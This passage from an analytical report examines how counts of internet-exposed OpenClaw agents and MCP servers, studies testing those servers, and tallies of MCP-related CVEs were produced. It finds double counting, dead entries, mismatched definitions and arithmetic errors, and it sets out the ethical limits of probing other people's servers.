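Three security companies made the early counts. Censys searched its stored scans for the title of the control page (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). Bitsight sent its own probe to the whole internet once a day (Cruz, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*). SecurityScorecard's published total kept rising, from 40,214 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* to over 135,000 in Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026).

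Most later counts come from the databases of companies that continuously scan the internet. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports one such count. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* gives a range, with one end from Shodan and the other from ZoomEye. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* gives the total from a public list of exposed agents. The newest figures are from Censys's annual report, which Pogorelec (2026) covers in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* and Sabin (2026) covers in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*.

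| Date (2026) | Counted by | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages with either of two older product names in the title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | over 30,000 | Different agents seen in at least one of 13 daily scans of one port |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Agents, on 28,663 addresses |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | over 135,000 | Agents, in a running total |
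| 31 March | CyberDesserts, from Censys's data | 63,070 | Services on four ports that had answered since 30 March |
| 7 April | Censys | 85,478 | Control pages |
| May | Shodan | about 65,000 | Database entries |
| May | ZoomEye | about 180,000 | Database entries |
| 1 June | Public watchboard | 605,904 | Listed agents |
| July | Censys | over 54,000 | Control pages |

### How much of the change was real

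The surge in January was real. The first version of the agent with a control page came out on 5 January, and Censys found two exposed pages six days later, according to Pogorelec. In the last week of the month, Censys's count rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000. Bitsight, using a separate scanner, found 177% more agents on 28 January than the day before, just after Google searches for the agent's original name peaked.

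Censys's count fell by a little over a third between 7 April and July, but the reason is unclear. Some owners may have closed their control pages, and others may have moved them behind services such as Cloudflare Tunnel, which give the owner remote access without exposing the page directly. Censys notes that nobody has published reliable figures on how many agents are behind Cloudflare.

Censys may also have changed how it counts. Its *state of the internet 2026 preview* (2026) reported that over 294,000 addresses exposed AI software, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The final report gave 267,915 and 164,088 for the same two months. Both totals were about a tenth lower, even though the final report covered 44 products and the preview 43. In August, Censys had removed some hosts from its count of industrial control systems because it decided they were probably not real, and it may have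 removed similar hosts from the AI figures too.

The growth rate barely changed, from 61% in the preview to 63% in the final report. But combining the preview's July figure with the final report's October figure would give 79%, and the reverse combination would give 46%.

### One day or thirteen

Bitsight's figure of over 30,000 includes every agent it saw on any of the 13 days. People were trying OpenClaw and then shutting it down, so fewer agents were online on any one day.

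Suppose 10,000 agents are online every day, and each day 16% of them disappear and the same number of new ones appear. That is roughly the daily rate at which Padilla's confirmed MCP servers vanished. After 13 days, a scanner that found all of them would have seen

$$10{,}000 \times (1 + 12 \times 0.16) = 29{,}200$$

different agents, nearly three times the number online on any day, with no growth in exposure. If the scanner identifies agents by address, it will also count an agent again when its owner restarts it on a new cloud machine.

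A list that keeps every entry can only grow. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* reported 250,586 entries on the public watchboard, which held 605,904 by 1 June. Censys, by contrast, counted 85,478 control pages in April and fewer in July. Each watchboard record includes the agent's activity state, which suggests that some listed agents are inactive.

SecurityScorecard's total may have built up in the same way. Constantinescu notes that its figure of 135,000 was a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. If the whole rise from 40,214 came from new installations, people would have exposed nearly 95,000 agents in at most a few days, more than Censys found in total two months later. The rise seems much more likely to come from a broader method of recognising the agent, or from a total that never drops dead entries. Penligent, a security vendor, relays a report that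 the total later passed 220,000.

Writers who quote these figures often lose track of the dates. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, reports more than 500,000 exposed OpenClaw agents in late March and "more than 30,000" with serious risks in the same reporting window. The smaller figure resembles Bitsight's, which covers a period ending on 8 February. The larger one is about eight times what CyberDesserts found in Censys's data on 31 March.

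### What counts as one agent

Suppose the dental practice runs OpenClaw on a rented server. The control page answers on the agent's usual port and also through a web server in front of it, which has its own domain name. A scan could count this one agent as one address, two services, or, if it stores the named website separately, three entries. The Censys query of 31 January searched both addresses and named websites, so it may have counted some agents twice.

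SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 agents on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 agents per address. Infosecurity Magazine presents the two numbers as the same finding in different units. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) leads with the 28,663 and says the number of agents grew past 40,000 during the research. A reader of the SiliconANGLE article could easily conclude that exposure had risen by 40%, when much or all of the difference may come from counting agents instead of addresses.

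Both articles also report that 63% of deployments were vulnerable and that attackers could take over 12,812 agents remotely. But 12,812 is 32% of the agents and 45% of the addresses, not 63% of either. The 63% may include other kinds of flaw, or it may come from an earlier stage of the count, since 12,812 is 63% of about 20,300. Multiplying 63% by 135,000 to estimate the number of vulnerable agents may therefore combine a percentage and a total from different counts.

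### Names and ports

The agent changed its name twice in the week when most of the counting began. It launched as Clawdbot, became Moltbot on 27 January, and was called OpenClaw by the end of the week. Censys's query on 31 January searched for the page titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any agent whose page title had already changed. Bitsight had found the first exposed agents under the name OpenClaw the day before.

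That probably made little difference on 31 January. But if a researcher had repeated the query in March, the count might have fallen sharply even though the agent was still spreading. However, Cruz reports that the number of installations under the old name Moltbot kept rising after the second name change, for reasons Bitsight could not identify.

Treating the names as separate products causes the opposite error. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, from the security company Hunt.io, calls Clawdbot and Moltbot "popular forks" of OpenClaw, which would make them separate projects. Adding up the week's counts for each name would count an agent three times if its owner had installed both updates.

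Hunt.io also lists ways to recognise the agent other than by page title, such as the headers it sends, its encryption certificate and the length of the page. CyberDesserts found that searching for services that announce the software's name can return a thousandth as many results as examining how the application responds. At that ratio, a name search would find about 60 of 63,070 agents.

A search can also miss agents on ports it does not cover. Bitsight's daily scan tried only port 18789, OpenClaw's default. CyberDesserts searched four ports and found 63,005 of its 63,070 agents on 18789. That does not show that nearly all agents use the default port, because the search covered only four ports.

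Cruz describes owners who put a web server in front of the agent so that they can reach it from anywhere, and such a page would normally answer on an ordinary web port. Censys's data on n8n, a popular workflow automation tool, suggest how common this may be. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 67% of exposed n8n servers had the program's own port open directly, without a protective proxy in front. If the same were true of OpenClaw, a search of the default port would miss about a third of the agents, and CyberDesserts' count of 63,070 would imply a total of about 94,000. Censys counted 85,478 a week later, so the choice of ports could explain the whole difference between the two counts.

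CyberDesserts compared the 63,070 in Censys's data with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks, partly because owners had responded to security warnings. It argues that the two figures are comparable because both companies recognise the application from its responses. But the companies could still search different ports or keep dead entries for different lengths of time. Censys's own count rose from 21,639 at the end of January to 63,070 at the end of March. Some owners surely closed their control pages, but you can't tell how many by comparing the 135,000 with the 63,070.

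### Adding two databases together

In spring 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed four flaws in OpenClaw, and accounts of them needed a figure for the number of exposed servers. A note published in May added Shodan's 65,000 to ZoomEye's 180,000 and reported 245,000. For two databases $S$ and $Z$, the number of different servers is

$$|S \cup Z| = |S| + |Z| - |S \cap Z|,$$

where the last term is the number of servers in both. The note left it out, which would be correct only if Shodan and ZoomEye had no server in common. Both companies scan the same internet for the same software, so that is very unlikely. If 90% of Shodan's servers were also in ZoomEye's database, the combined total would be 186,500. If all of them were, it would be 180,000.

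The total could be lower even than 180,000, because some of the entries may be dead. If half of ZoomEye's were, the total would be between 90,000 and 155,000, depending on the overlap. In the 2024 comparison by Censys's researchers, only 10% of ZoomEye's entries were still live. The share of dead entries was probably smaller for OpenClaw, because its exposed control pages could have been at most a few months old, but it may not have been zero.

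ThaiCERT reported the same two figures as a range, from 65,000 to 180,000, which avoids counting servers twice. The true number could still be above the range if both databases missed many agents, such as those behind a web server with its own domain name, or below it if both held many dead entries.

### MCP servers

Counts of MCP servers vary just as much. Knostic found 1,862 in mid-2025, and Censys had more than 21,000 in its database in May 2026. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg took Knostic's low number as a sign that adoption still had a long way to go. That may have been true, but Knostic's filters searched only what Shodan had stored, so they could have missed a server with a plain front page.

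Knostic checked 119 servers by hand, and Goldberg concludes from them that none of the servers were secure. But Knostic had identified servers by completing a handshake without logging in. This method would have missed any server that required a login, so the result can't show what share of all MCP servers were open.

Censys scanned with a probe that uses the protocol. On 28 April 2026, four days after the scan began, it had found 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses. On 6 May its total was more than 21,000. If that increase were all growth in the number of services, it would be a rise of 68% in eight days.

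A scan that is still filling up would produce the same pattern. Suppose the number of servers, $N$, never changes, and each day the scan finds a fixed share of those it has not yet found. After $t$ days it has found

$$F(t) = N\,(1 - e^{-kt}),$$

where $k$ sets the speed of the search. Both of Censys's totals fit this formula if $N$ is about 23,300 and the scan finds about 17% of the remaining servers each day. There would then have been no growth at all. This doesn't prove that there was none, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and Censys published only two totals. But the slowdown fits a scan that is filling up. Censys added about 3,100 services a day in the first four days and about 1,100 a day in the next eight.

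The data for 28 April alone can be counted in several ways. There were 12,520 services, but 1,141 of them offered no tools or anything else. Of the rest, 6,043 had a set of tools found nowhere else and 5,336 had the same set as at least one other service, so there were between about 6,000 and 8,700 different sets. Services were also spread unevenly across addresses. The 1,871 addresses with more than one service accounted for about 5,600 services, or 45% of the total.

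Censys published these breakdowns itself, and other companies would do well to do the same. It noted that 319 of the services were regional copies of one project, the Civic Agent Network, each with its own server name, so someone counting names would have mistaken them for 319 different products. It also flagged the apparent honeypot on 18 hosts instead of reporting its fake keys as a leak.

To sort services by purpose, Censys matched tool names against lists of text patterns. It published the patterns and said that the results were inferences. A service could fall into several categories or none. The published category totals add up to about 6,100, so at least half of the 12,520 services had no category.

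The patterns also affect how alarming the result looks. Censys put 687 services in a category called "system control", which covers running commands and managing processes, but only about 90 services had a tool with a name as explicit as "run_command" or "shell_exec". Censys adds that such a tool may not work.

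## What does testing live servers add to counting them?

Censys listed the tools of the servers it found but did not run any of the tools. Researchers who test live servers also request actions from them and study the responses. This can reveal whether a server enforces a login and whether its tools have flaws. But the servers belong to other people, so careful researchers limit what they send, which limits what the tests can prove.

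### When a missing login is a security hole

The Model Context Protocol specification doesn't require a login, so a server without one doesn't violate it. Whether the server is vulnerable depends on what it can access and what its owner intended to let strangers do.

A public weather service has little to protect and is probably open on purpose, like Microsoft's official server for technical documentation, which requires no login. The main risk is overuse. Cruz points out that a server may pass requests to a paid service using its owner's key, so the owner pays for strangers' requests.

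The risk from a database interface depends on the data it exposes. The same program, with the same tool names, could give access to a museum's catalogue or a dental practice's billing records. Censys found 1,056 services with tools for querying databases. It hoped that many were templates with no real database behind them, but could not confirm this.

A tool that runs commands on the server's own machine without requiring a login is nearly always a security hole, because a stranger could read whatever the server can read. The main exception is a service designed to run strangers' code in an isolated, disposable environment. Censys found one server that seemed to be on somebody's personal laptop and offered a command shell and access to the clipboard. The owner is unlikely to have meant to share either with the public.

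Researchers can't observe whether an owner meant to leave a server open, so they infer it from the server's tools. Cruz retrieved tool lists from roughly 1,000 servers without logging in. Some were open for good reasons, such as offering public documentation, but one would have let a stranger delete parts of a company's running systems.

### Listing tools and running them

A server can show its tools to everyone and still refuse to run some of them. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* gives the example of a shop whose server lets any agent browse the products and asks the user to sign in only when the agent requests that user's orders. AWS lets agents search its documentation without a login but requires credentials to operate a customer's cloud account, and both go through the same address. *MCP Security*, part of the documentation for the Java framework Spring, describes a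 setting that protects tool calls and leaves the tool list public.

For *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, the cloud-security company Wiz tested servers that organisations had left reachable from the internet. About 70% gave their full tool list to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system. A researcher who stopped after retrieving the tool list could record all of the first group as servers without a login, but roughly six in ten of those servers returned data and one or two in ten exposed something sensitive.

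Wiz doesn't publish the number of servers behind these percentages, and it sells protection against the problem. The 42% misses any server that has only tools for writing or deleting, because Wiz didn't call those tools, but some of the "real data" may have been public.

### From 92% to 23%

Padilla searched eleven sources in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, with up to 4,110 candidate addresses per run. Over the four runs, 640 different servers completed the MCP handshake. Padilla's testing program then sent test inputs to 414 of them and examined the replies. The tests led to 68 flaw reports to the software's maintainers.

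The program scores each finding from 0 to 100 for confidence, and Padilla alone reviewed those that scored at least 70. For the more serious ones, Padilla also built a demonstration and ran it against the live server. The paper reports how many flaws passed this review but not how many findings failed it, so readers can't calculate the program's precision.

Not all of the paper's counts of affected servers went through that review. They include 47 servers with signs of tool poisoning and 38 with signs of command injection. Leaving out login problems, the nine remaining counts add up to 275, about four times the 68 verified flaws, though one server can appear in several counts. Padilla warns that the counts are estimates. The reports concern software packages, so one flaw could affect several live servers, and one server could have several flaws. Dividing 68 by 414 therefore does not show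 that 16% of servers are flawed.

The paper reports that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth, the standard login system behind "sign in with Google" buttons. A server without OAuth can still require a fixed token or a key. In a separate table, Padilla reports that 106 of the 464 servers in the third run (22.8%) let callers use their tools without any credential.

The 414 servers come from all four runs and the 464 from only one, and the paper doesn't report how many are in both groups. Still, the difference between the groups can't explain the gap. The third run left out 176 of the 640 servers. Even if all 176 were open, the total would be 106 + 176 = 282 open servers. At least 132 of the 414 tested servers must therefore have required some credential, assuming servers kept the same settings between runs and had tools to call.

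Both percentages exclude servers that refused the opening message, and a server that required an OAuth login immediately would have refused it. The 91.8% figure could therefore be that high even if most MCP servers used OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues included servers with logins in their survey of 7,973 live servers. They found that 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 40.55% had no login. The table applies both definitions to both studies.

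| Definition | Study | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | Padilla | 380 of 414 tested | 91.8% |
| No OAuth | Zhou and colleagues | 5,545 of 7,973 | 69.5% |
| No login of any kind | Zhou and colleagues | 3,233 of 7,973 | 40.5% |
| No credential needed to use tools | Padilla | 106 of 464 in the third run | 22.8% |

The 40.5% may be too high an estimate of the share of servers that let anyone run their tools, which is how Zhou and colleagues describe it. Their script relied on the opening handshake, so it may have counted servers that ask for a login only when somebody calls a protected tool. Among the servers that listed their tools to Wiz, six in ten returned data to anyone. If the same were true of the 3,233 servers behind the 40.5%, the share would fall to about 24%. That is close to Padilla's 22.8%, but the match may be luck, since the three groups of servers are so different.

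When Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so we can't calculate a rate from these findings.

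Servers that require a login can also be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in the login process of each. They checked their tool's 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325.

But the 119 tested servers are not typical of the 2,428 servers with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues could only test servers that let an unknown program register itself, and they had to drop 316 servers that were behind strict company access controls. The most common flaw, found on 114 of the 119 servers, was that this open registration accepted any address as the place to send login codes. Servers without open registration can't have that flaw, so the 100% figure can't be extended to them.

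### The number 687

Padilla reports 687 tools that can run shell commands and need no login, spread across the 640 confirmed servers. Censys had earlier reported 687 services in its "system control" category. Padilla's figure counts tools, while Censys's counts services in a population about 20 times larger. The two figures could match by chance.

Padilla's 687 shell tools are hard to reconcile with the paper's other totals, though. Padilla describes the servers rated critical as those with shell tools and no login. The second, third and fourth runs found 17, 41 and 35 of these, so at most 93 different servers. The paper gives no critical count for the first run, which confirmed 72 servers. Even if all 72 were critical, the 687 tools would be on at most 165 servers, an average of more than four each. Counting only the other three runs, the average would be more than seven.

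That is possible, since some servers offer many ways to control a computer, but Padilla gives no breakdown by server or tool name to check it against. Without one, there is no good basis for citing the two figures as independent results that agree.

### Gone after three days

Padilla counted a server as gone if the next run could not confirm it as a working MCP server. The 193 servers (41.6%) counted as gone three days after the third run may therefore include some that had not shut down or added a login. A hosting platform may have put them to sleep, their network may have started blocking the scanner, or they may have taken longer to connect than the ten seconds the scanner allowed.

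Much of the loss seems to have come from the measurement. The fourth run lost 193 of the third run's 464 servers and found only 25 new ones. If that continued, only about five servers would be left within a month, at a time when the official registry was adding almost 200 entries a day. The second run had confirmed only 140 servers, and the third found more than three times as many from a list of candidates only 13% longer. The number of live servers can't have tripled in three days, so the search or the test must have worked better in the third run, and it could just as easily have worked worse in the fourth.

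Of the 41 servers rated critical, 9 (22%) disappeared, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla suggests the dangerous servers last longer because people depend on them for real work. Another possibility is that servers with shell tools tend to run on rented machines that stay on, while more of the others are on platforms that put idle programs to sleep. The paper's introduction says the nine had been fixed or taken down, but a later section says disappearing doesn't prove a fix.

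Padilla's scanner records the type of error for each failed attempt. Publishing those records would help separate servers that refused the connection from those that were too slow or no longer had an address.

### What researchers may do to other people's servers

Laws on computer misuse differ between countries, but many depend on whether the owner authorised the access. The lack of a login requirement doesn't clearly amount to permission. The legal and ethical risk grows with how much the researcher makes the server do.

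Searching a scanning company's database is the safest method, because the researcher sends nothing to the server. The main danger is in publishing the results, since attackers can use a list of open addresses.

Asking a server for its tools is a small step further. Any agent would make the same request, and Censys stopped there. Even so, a researcher can come across secrets, because some servers also list their data and settings.

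When a researcher calls a tool, the server acts on the request. It might send a message or charge a card, and the researcher may not be able to tell beforehand. One server that Wiz found had a tool for sending texts and emails to a whole group of people. Since March 2025, the protocol has let authors label a tool as read-only or destructive. Wiz writes that nearly all the servers it found use an older version without these labels, but that may only reflect the version that Wiz's client proposed in the handshake. In any case, the labels are only the author's own description of the tool.

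Wiz called tools that seemed only to read data, and some returned private information, including the balance of a named person's retirement account. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. But to test open registration, they had to submit made-up client programs to strangers' systems, and each accepted submission probably left an entry there.

Padilla followed the Menlo Report, an ethical framework for computer security research, and gave maintainers at least 90 days to respond before publishing a flaw. Padilla ran no tests that might overload a server and sent only harmless commands to shell tools. When a server returned more rows than it should have in one database test, Padilla noted the size of the reply without reading it. Those precautions protect people's privacy, but the rows still left the owner's server. In some countries, running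 even a harmless command without permission may also be an offence.

Testers who hold back can also end up with weaker evidence. Padilla asked one server to fetch an internal address where its hosting company keeps temporary credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for other addresses, and Padilla concluded that the credentials were within reach. But a long delay is also typical when an address never answers and the program eventually gives up. The test shows a real flaw, that the server would try any address it was given, but it doesn't show that the server reached the credentials. Wiz retrieved the credentials from a small number of servers, which is much stronger proof but much harder to justify without the owner's consent.

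Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing their own copies of the servers. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted fake secrets in a test environment, ran servers from public code repositories there, and checked whether the secrets appeared in text that a model would read. Only 35 of the 100 repositories completed a basic scan. In a more thorough second pass, 33 of the 35 ran again, and planted data appeared in the output of 12. Some of the 12 may have been working as intended, since a tool for reading files is supposed to return their contents.

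A copy also lacks the settings the real owner chose. A copy of the dental practice's billing server would have the same code, but testing it couldn't show whether the practice had turned on the login or which patient records the real server could open.

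## What does a CVE count measure?

The standard way for a tester to tell other users about a confirmed flaw in a server's software is to get it into the CVE list, where each entry has a number such as CVE-2026-33032 (the missing login check in nginx-ui). Writers then add up the entries to show how insecure agent software is. Their totals for MCP mostly lie between seven and 50, but one company found 6,802. A CVE total counts published records, so it depends on how hard people looked for flaws and what the issuers of the numbers accepted, as well as on how many flaws exist.

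### From a flaw to a record

Suppose a researcher discovers that the dental practice's calendar server passes event titles to the shell. The researcher tells the maintainer, and one of them asks for a CVE number. Several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue one. Large software companies usually issue them for their own products. GitHub issues them for open-source projects that use its advisory system, and MITRE, the non-profit that runs the list for the US government, covers software that has no other CNA.

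The CNA decides whether the report describes a vulnerability and, if so, how many CVE numbers to assign. As a rule, flaws that can be fixed independently get separate numbers. If the calendar server also passed event locations to the shell through a different piece of code, the CNA could issue two. Products that contain the same faulty library share one number, but if the library can be used safely and the products use it unsafely, each product gets its own.

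The CNA then publishes a description and often a severity score from 0 to 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, copies each record and has traditionally added its own score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. The NVD fell behind in February 2024 and built up a large backlog. In April 2025 the government's contract with MITRE came within a day of lapsing before officials extended it. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would routinely analyse only the records it considers most important, such as flaws known to be exploited and flaws in software the federal government uses. Flaws in a small MCP server will rarely qualify, so anyone who counts by the NVD's product labels may miss them.

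A flaw can also go without a CVE number. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes one in LangFlow, IBM's open-source program for building AI workflows. Anyone who could reach a LangFlow page could run commands on the machine behind it without logging in. OX, which sells software security tools, reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and followed up repeatedly until the maintainers acknowledged it on 18 March. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow reachable from the internet. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, which lists the affected products, gives the CVE number as "Unassigned", so the flaw is not included in CVE totals.

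### Four biases

The people who run vulnerability databases have complained about such totals for years. Steve Christey, who worked on the CVE list at MITRE, and Brian Martin, who worked on a separate vulnerability database, argued in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) that most statistics drawn from such databases have serious faults of method. They named four kinds of bias behind these faults.

Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine and how. In August 2008 a single researcher searched for one kind of mistake in handling symlinks (files that point to other files). The method was crude but worked, and it produced a spike that stood out in ten years of records, even though programmers were not suddenly making more of these mistakes. OX's researchers did something similar with agent software in 2026. They looked for one pattern in product after product, and the results now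 make up a visible part of the MCP totals.

Publication bias comes from which findings researchers make public. Christey and Martin knew a prominent finder of flaws in industrial control systems who had stopped publishing details to keep them as a business advantage. They expected journalists to write about the change in the number of such flaws from 2012 to 2013 without mentioning this. In agent software, OX's advisory withholds the names of three affected products. A fourth, the agent platform LettaAI, repaired its own website after OX ran commands on its servers, and that flaw has no CVE number either.

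Christey and Martin coined the term abstraction bias for differences in how people divide flaws into entries, which they considered the most common source of trouble for analysts. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives each flaw its own. The security company Endor Labs describes three flaws, made public on 20 January 2026, in Anthropic's MCP server for the version-control program Git. These flaws add three to a count of CVEs but one to a count of flawed products. They add nothing to a count of CVE-2026 numbers because their identifiers begin with CVE-2025.

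Measurement bias enters when people analyse and score a flaw. According to Christey and Martin, database staff often give a vague report the worst possible score, and journalists compare products by raw totals without checking how severe the flaws are. OX rates its LangFlow finding as critical, and gives the same rating to a flaw in LiteLLM, a program for managing access to language models, although the attacker needs a LiteLLM account first. A count of critical flaws treats these two the same as the one in Bisheng, an AI platform that also requires an account but lets anybody register, so its login offers little protection.

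### Linux and the flaws still to be found

A change in who issues CVE numbers can greatly change the count, as happened with Linux. Until early 2024, researchers and companies that distribute Linux requested most CVE numbers for its kernel, the core of the operating system. In February 2024 the kernel project became a CNA and began issuing its own. According to its documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when the bug is fixed, so the team cautiously assigns a number to any bug fix it identifies as possibly relevant. The kernel's annual total rose from about 300 in 2023 to more than 3,000 in 2024, largely because of this change in who assigned the numbers and how.

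Counting more carefully would not by itself reveal how many flaws remain. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla examined whether finding and fixing flaws makes software measurably better, and he found no clear improvement in the available data. One explanation is that there are so many undiscovered flaws that removing some hardly changes the rate at which people find more. In that case, a long list of fixed flaws shows little more than that people searched for them.

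Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful answer for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. In a 2006 paper, they worked out when each of 140 reported vulnerabilities had entered the code. They found that 62% were already there at the start of the seven and a half years they studied, and that people reported these old flaws less often over time, as one would expect if fewer remained to be found.

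Researchers could apply a similar method to MCP servers, most of which have a public history of every change. They could date each flaw to the change that introduced it, and so separate new mistakes from old ones that were only recently noticed. But people have had less time to find recent mistakes, so a drop in flaws from the latest months might only mean that nobody has found them yet.

### Thirty CVEs in sixty days

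The best-known MCP total is "30 CVEs in 60 days", for January and February 2026. The oldest dated source that gives any breakdown of it is *The Fourth Layer* (kai_security_ai, 2026), posted on 24 February. Its author, Kai, recalls having counted 30 CVEs three weeks earlier and puts the new total at 33. The posts describe Kai as an "autonomous AI security researcher", and one of them, *Someone Asked My MCP Security API How to Exploit a Vulnerable Server* (kai_security_ai, 2026), also mentions a human operator.

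Kai's categories add up to 32, not 33. The post refers to "33 CVEs in six weeks", but if 30 of them were already on the list three weeks earlier, only three came in the second three weeks. Researchers may have published a burst of flaws in January. However, compiling a list for the first time produces the same pattern, because it means adding months of older flaws at once.

The figure soon circulated in two incompatible versions. AI Agent Digest's *30 CVEs in 60 Days* presents it as a rate. Fazulyanov's *30 CVEs and Counting* (2026) presents it as the total for the roughly 15 months MCP has existed, with about 15 of the 30 falling in 2026. That would make the 2026 rate about half as high. Neither article lists the 30 flaws. Both sort MCP flaws into three layers, as Kai had done, but they define the layers differently.

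*MCP Security 2026* (2026), an article from March, raises the number to "over 30" and divides it by type: 43% shell injection, 20% flaws in developers' tools, 13% faulty logins, 10% file-path flaws and 14% other. Allowing for rounding, these percentages fit 13, 6, 4, 3 and 4 flaws out of exactly 30. Kai's list also has 13 flaws in the two categories where a server runs text it is given as a command or as code. This makes it more likely that the articles repeat one count than that several people counted independently and agreed, though it doesn't prove that the articles share a source.

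The introduction to the March article describes the worst of the new CVEs as a flaw rated 9.6 out of 10 in a package with nearly half a million downloads. That flaw, CVE-2025-6514 in the connection program mcp-remote, falls outside the 60 days, since the article's own timeline dates it to July 2025. Blaine's *Your MCP Server Is Probably Vulnerable* gives the same impression by opening with the 30 CVEs of January and February and naming this flaw as the worst offender two sentences later.

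Only some of the 30 can be identified. The articles and Endor Labs name seven flaws that were public by about the end of February: the three in the Git server and one each in MCPJam Inspector (a testing tool), Dive (a desktop program that runs MCP servers), the code editor Cursor and the official MCP programming kit for the language Go. Others certainly existed. Kai mentions a second flaw in Dive and a linked dataset of all 33, and OX lists two more flaws with 2026 CVE numbers but no dates.

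Other counts of MCP flaws from the same months reached very different totals. Dumbris (2026), in *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup*, tried to list every confirmed flaw from January through March and found nine. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026*, written after mid-April, counts at least seven in the NVD. agentlair.dev's *MCP Security Vulnerabilities in 2026* reports more than 40 from January to April. Blaine cites the Vulnerable MCP Project, a public catalogue that tracks 50.

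| Source | Period | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.directory | no start date | at least 7 | NVD entries for named MCP components |
| Dumbris | January to March 2026 | 9 | "Confirmed" CVEs, two of them still without a score |
| Fazulyanov | about 15 months to early 2026 | 30 | All MCP CVEs |
| AI Agent Digest | 60 days | 30 | CVEs in servers, client programs and kits |
| kai_security_ai | "six weeks" to 24 February 2026 | 33 | CVEs in servers, tools, host programs and editors |
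| agentlair.dev | January to April 2026 | over 40 | CVEs in MCP implementations |
| Blaine | running total | 50 | Vulnerabilities in a catalogue, 13 of them critical |

Dumbris's list of nine can't be complete, because it omits the three Git server flaws, the one in Dive and the one in nginx-ui, all public before the end of March. The flaw in mcp-remote dates from 2025, as does one in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers, yet Dumbris writes that MCP had no CVEs in 2024 or 2025. Dumbris concludes from the jump to nine that the rate is accelerating, but some of that apparent acceleration comes from wrongly starting at zero.

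Taken at face value, the figures from agentlair.dev suggest the opposite trend, but probably because nobody had updated the older number. They give more than 30 CVEs for January and February and more than 40 by April, which would leave only about ten for the following weeks. OX alone announced ten in April, so hardly any other MCP flaws would have appeared in that time, which is hard to believe.

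A total like this is only useful with a rule for what it includes. mcp-security-workshop (2026), a catalogue compiled on 31 March, includes documented exploits, assigned CVEs and published demonstrations, and excludes theoretical risks unless somebody has shown a working attack. Someone else could apply that rule and compare the results. The catalogue's total would still differ from a count of CVEs, because a flaw can have a working demonstration but no CVE number.

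### From seven to 6,802

A researcher listing CVEs for MCP has to decide how to match the records to the software. A keyword search brings in unrelated results, which is why *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* kept only 24 of its 119 records. The search also misses flaws in products whose records don't mention the protocol. Matching by product name avoids the unrelated results but requires a list of products, and the researcher must decide whether being able to start MCP servers is enough to put a program such as LiteLLM on it.

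Matching by dependency produces the largest totals. Almost every program includes other people's code, and software can list these components and look up each one's known flaws. The security company Securin scanned 2,518 MCP repositories and found 6,802 different CVEs. That is 283 times the 24 left from the keyword search and nearly a thousand times mcp.directory's seven.

Most of this total may have nothing to do with MCP. The flaw that Securin calls the most prevalent, CVE-2022-0563, is in two Linux utilities that change a user's name details and command shell. Another, found in 868 servers, is a 2010 flaw in a standard Linux library that lets a logged-in user slow a machine down with a complicated file search. The dental practice's calendar server might be packaged with all of this software and never use it. But if the server included a faulty component that reads incoming web requests,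 and the practice ran the server as a web service, that inherited flaw would matter as much as one the server's author had written.

Owners can therefore use Securin's list of components to see what to look into, but not how many ways there are to attack a server. Attackers' interest is also much narrower than the list, since only 15 of the 6,802 flaws are in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited.

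Securin divides 6,802 by the number of servers and reports nearly three CVEs per server on average. But 6,802 is the number of *different* CVEs, and most servers share theirs with others. Four of them alone appear in 350, 868, 1,101 and 778 servers, a total of 3,097 appearances. Even if every other CVE appeared only once, the average would be

$$\frac{(6{,}802 - 4) + 3{,}097}{2{,}518} \approx 3.9,$$

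and the true average is presumably much higher. Some of Securin's percentages don't match its counts either. It gives 1,101 servers as 26.33%, when 1,101 out of 2,518 is 43.7%.

The total depends heavily on the unit counted. A flaw in a component that 1,101 servers include counts as one CVE, one faulty library or 1,101 servers to update. Counting the flaw once per server makes the ecosystem look worse each time another server uses the library, even though nobody has written a new bug.

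### One design choice, ten or more CVEs

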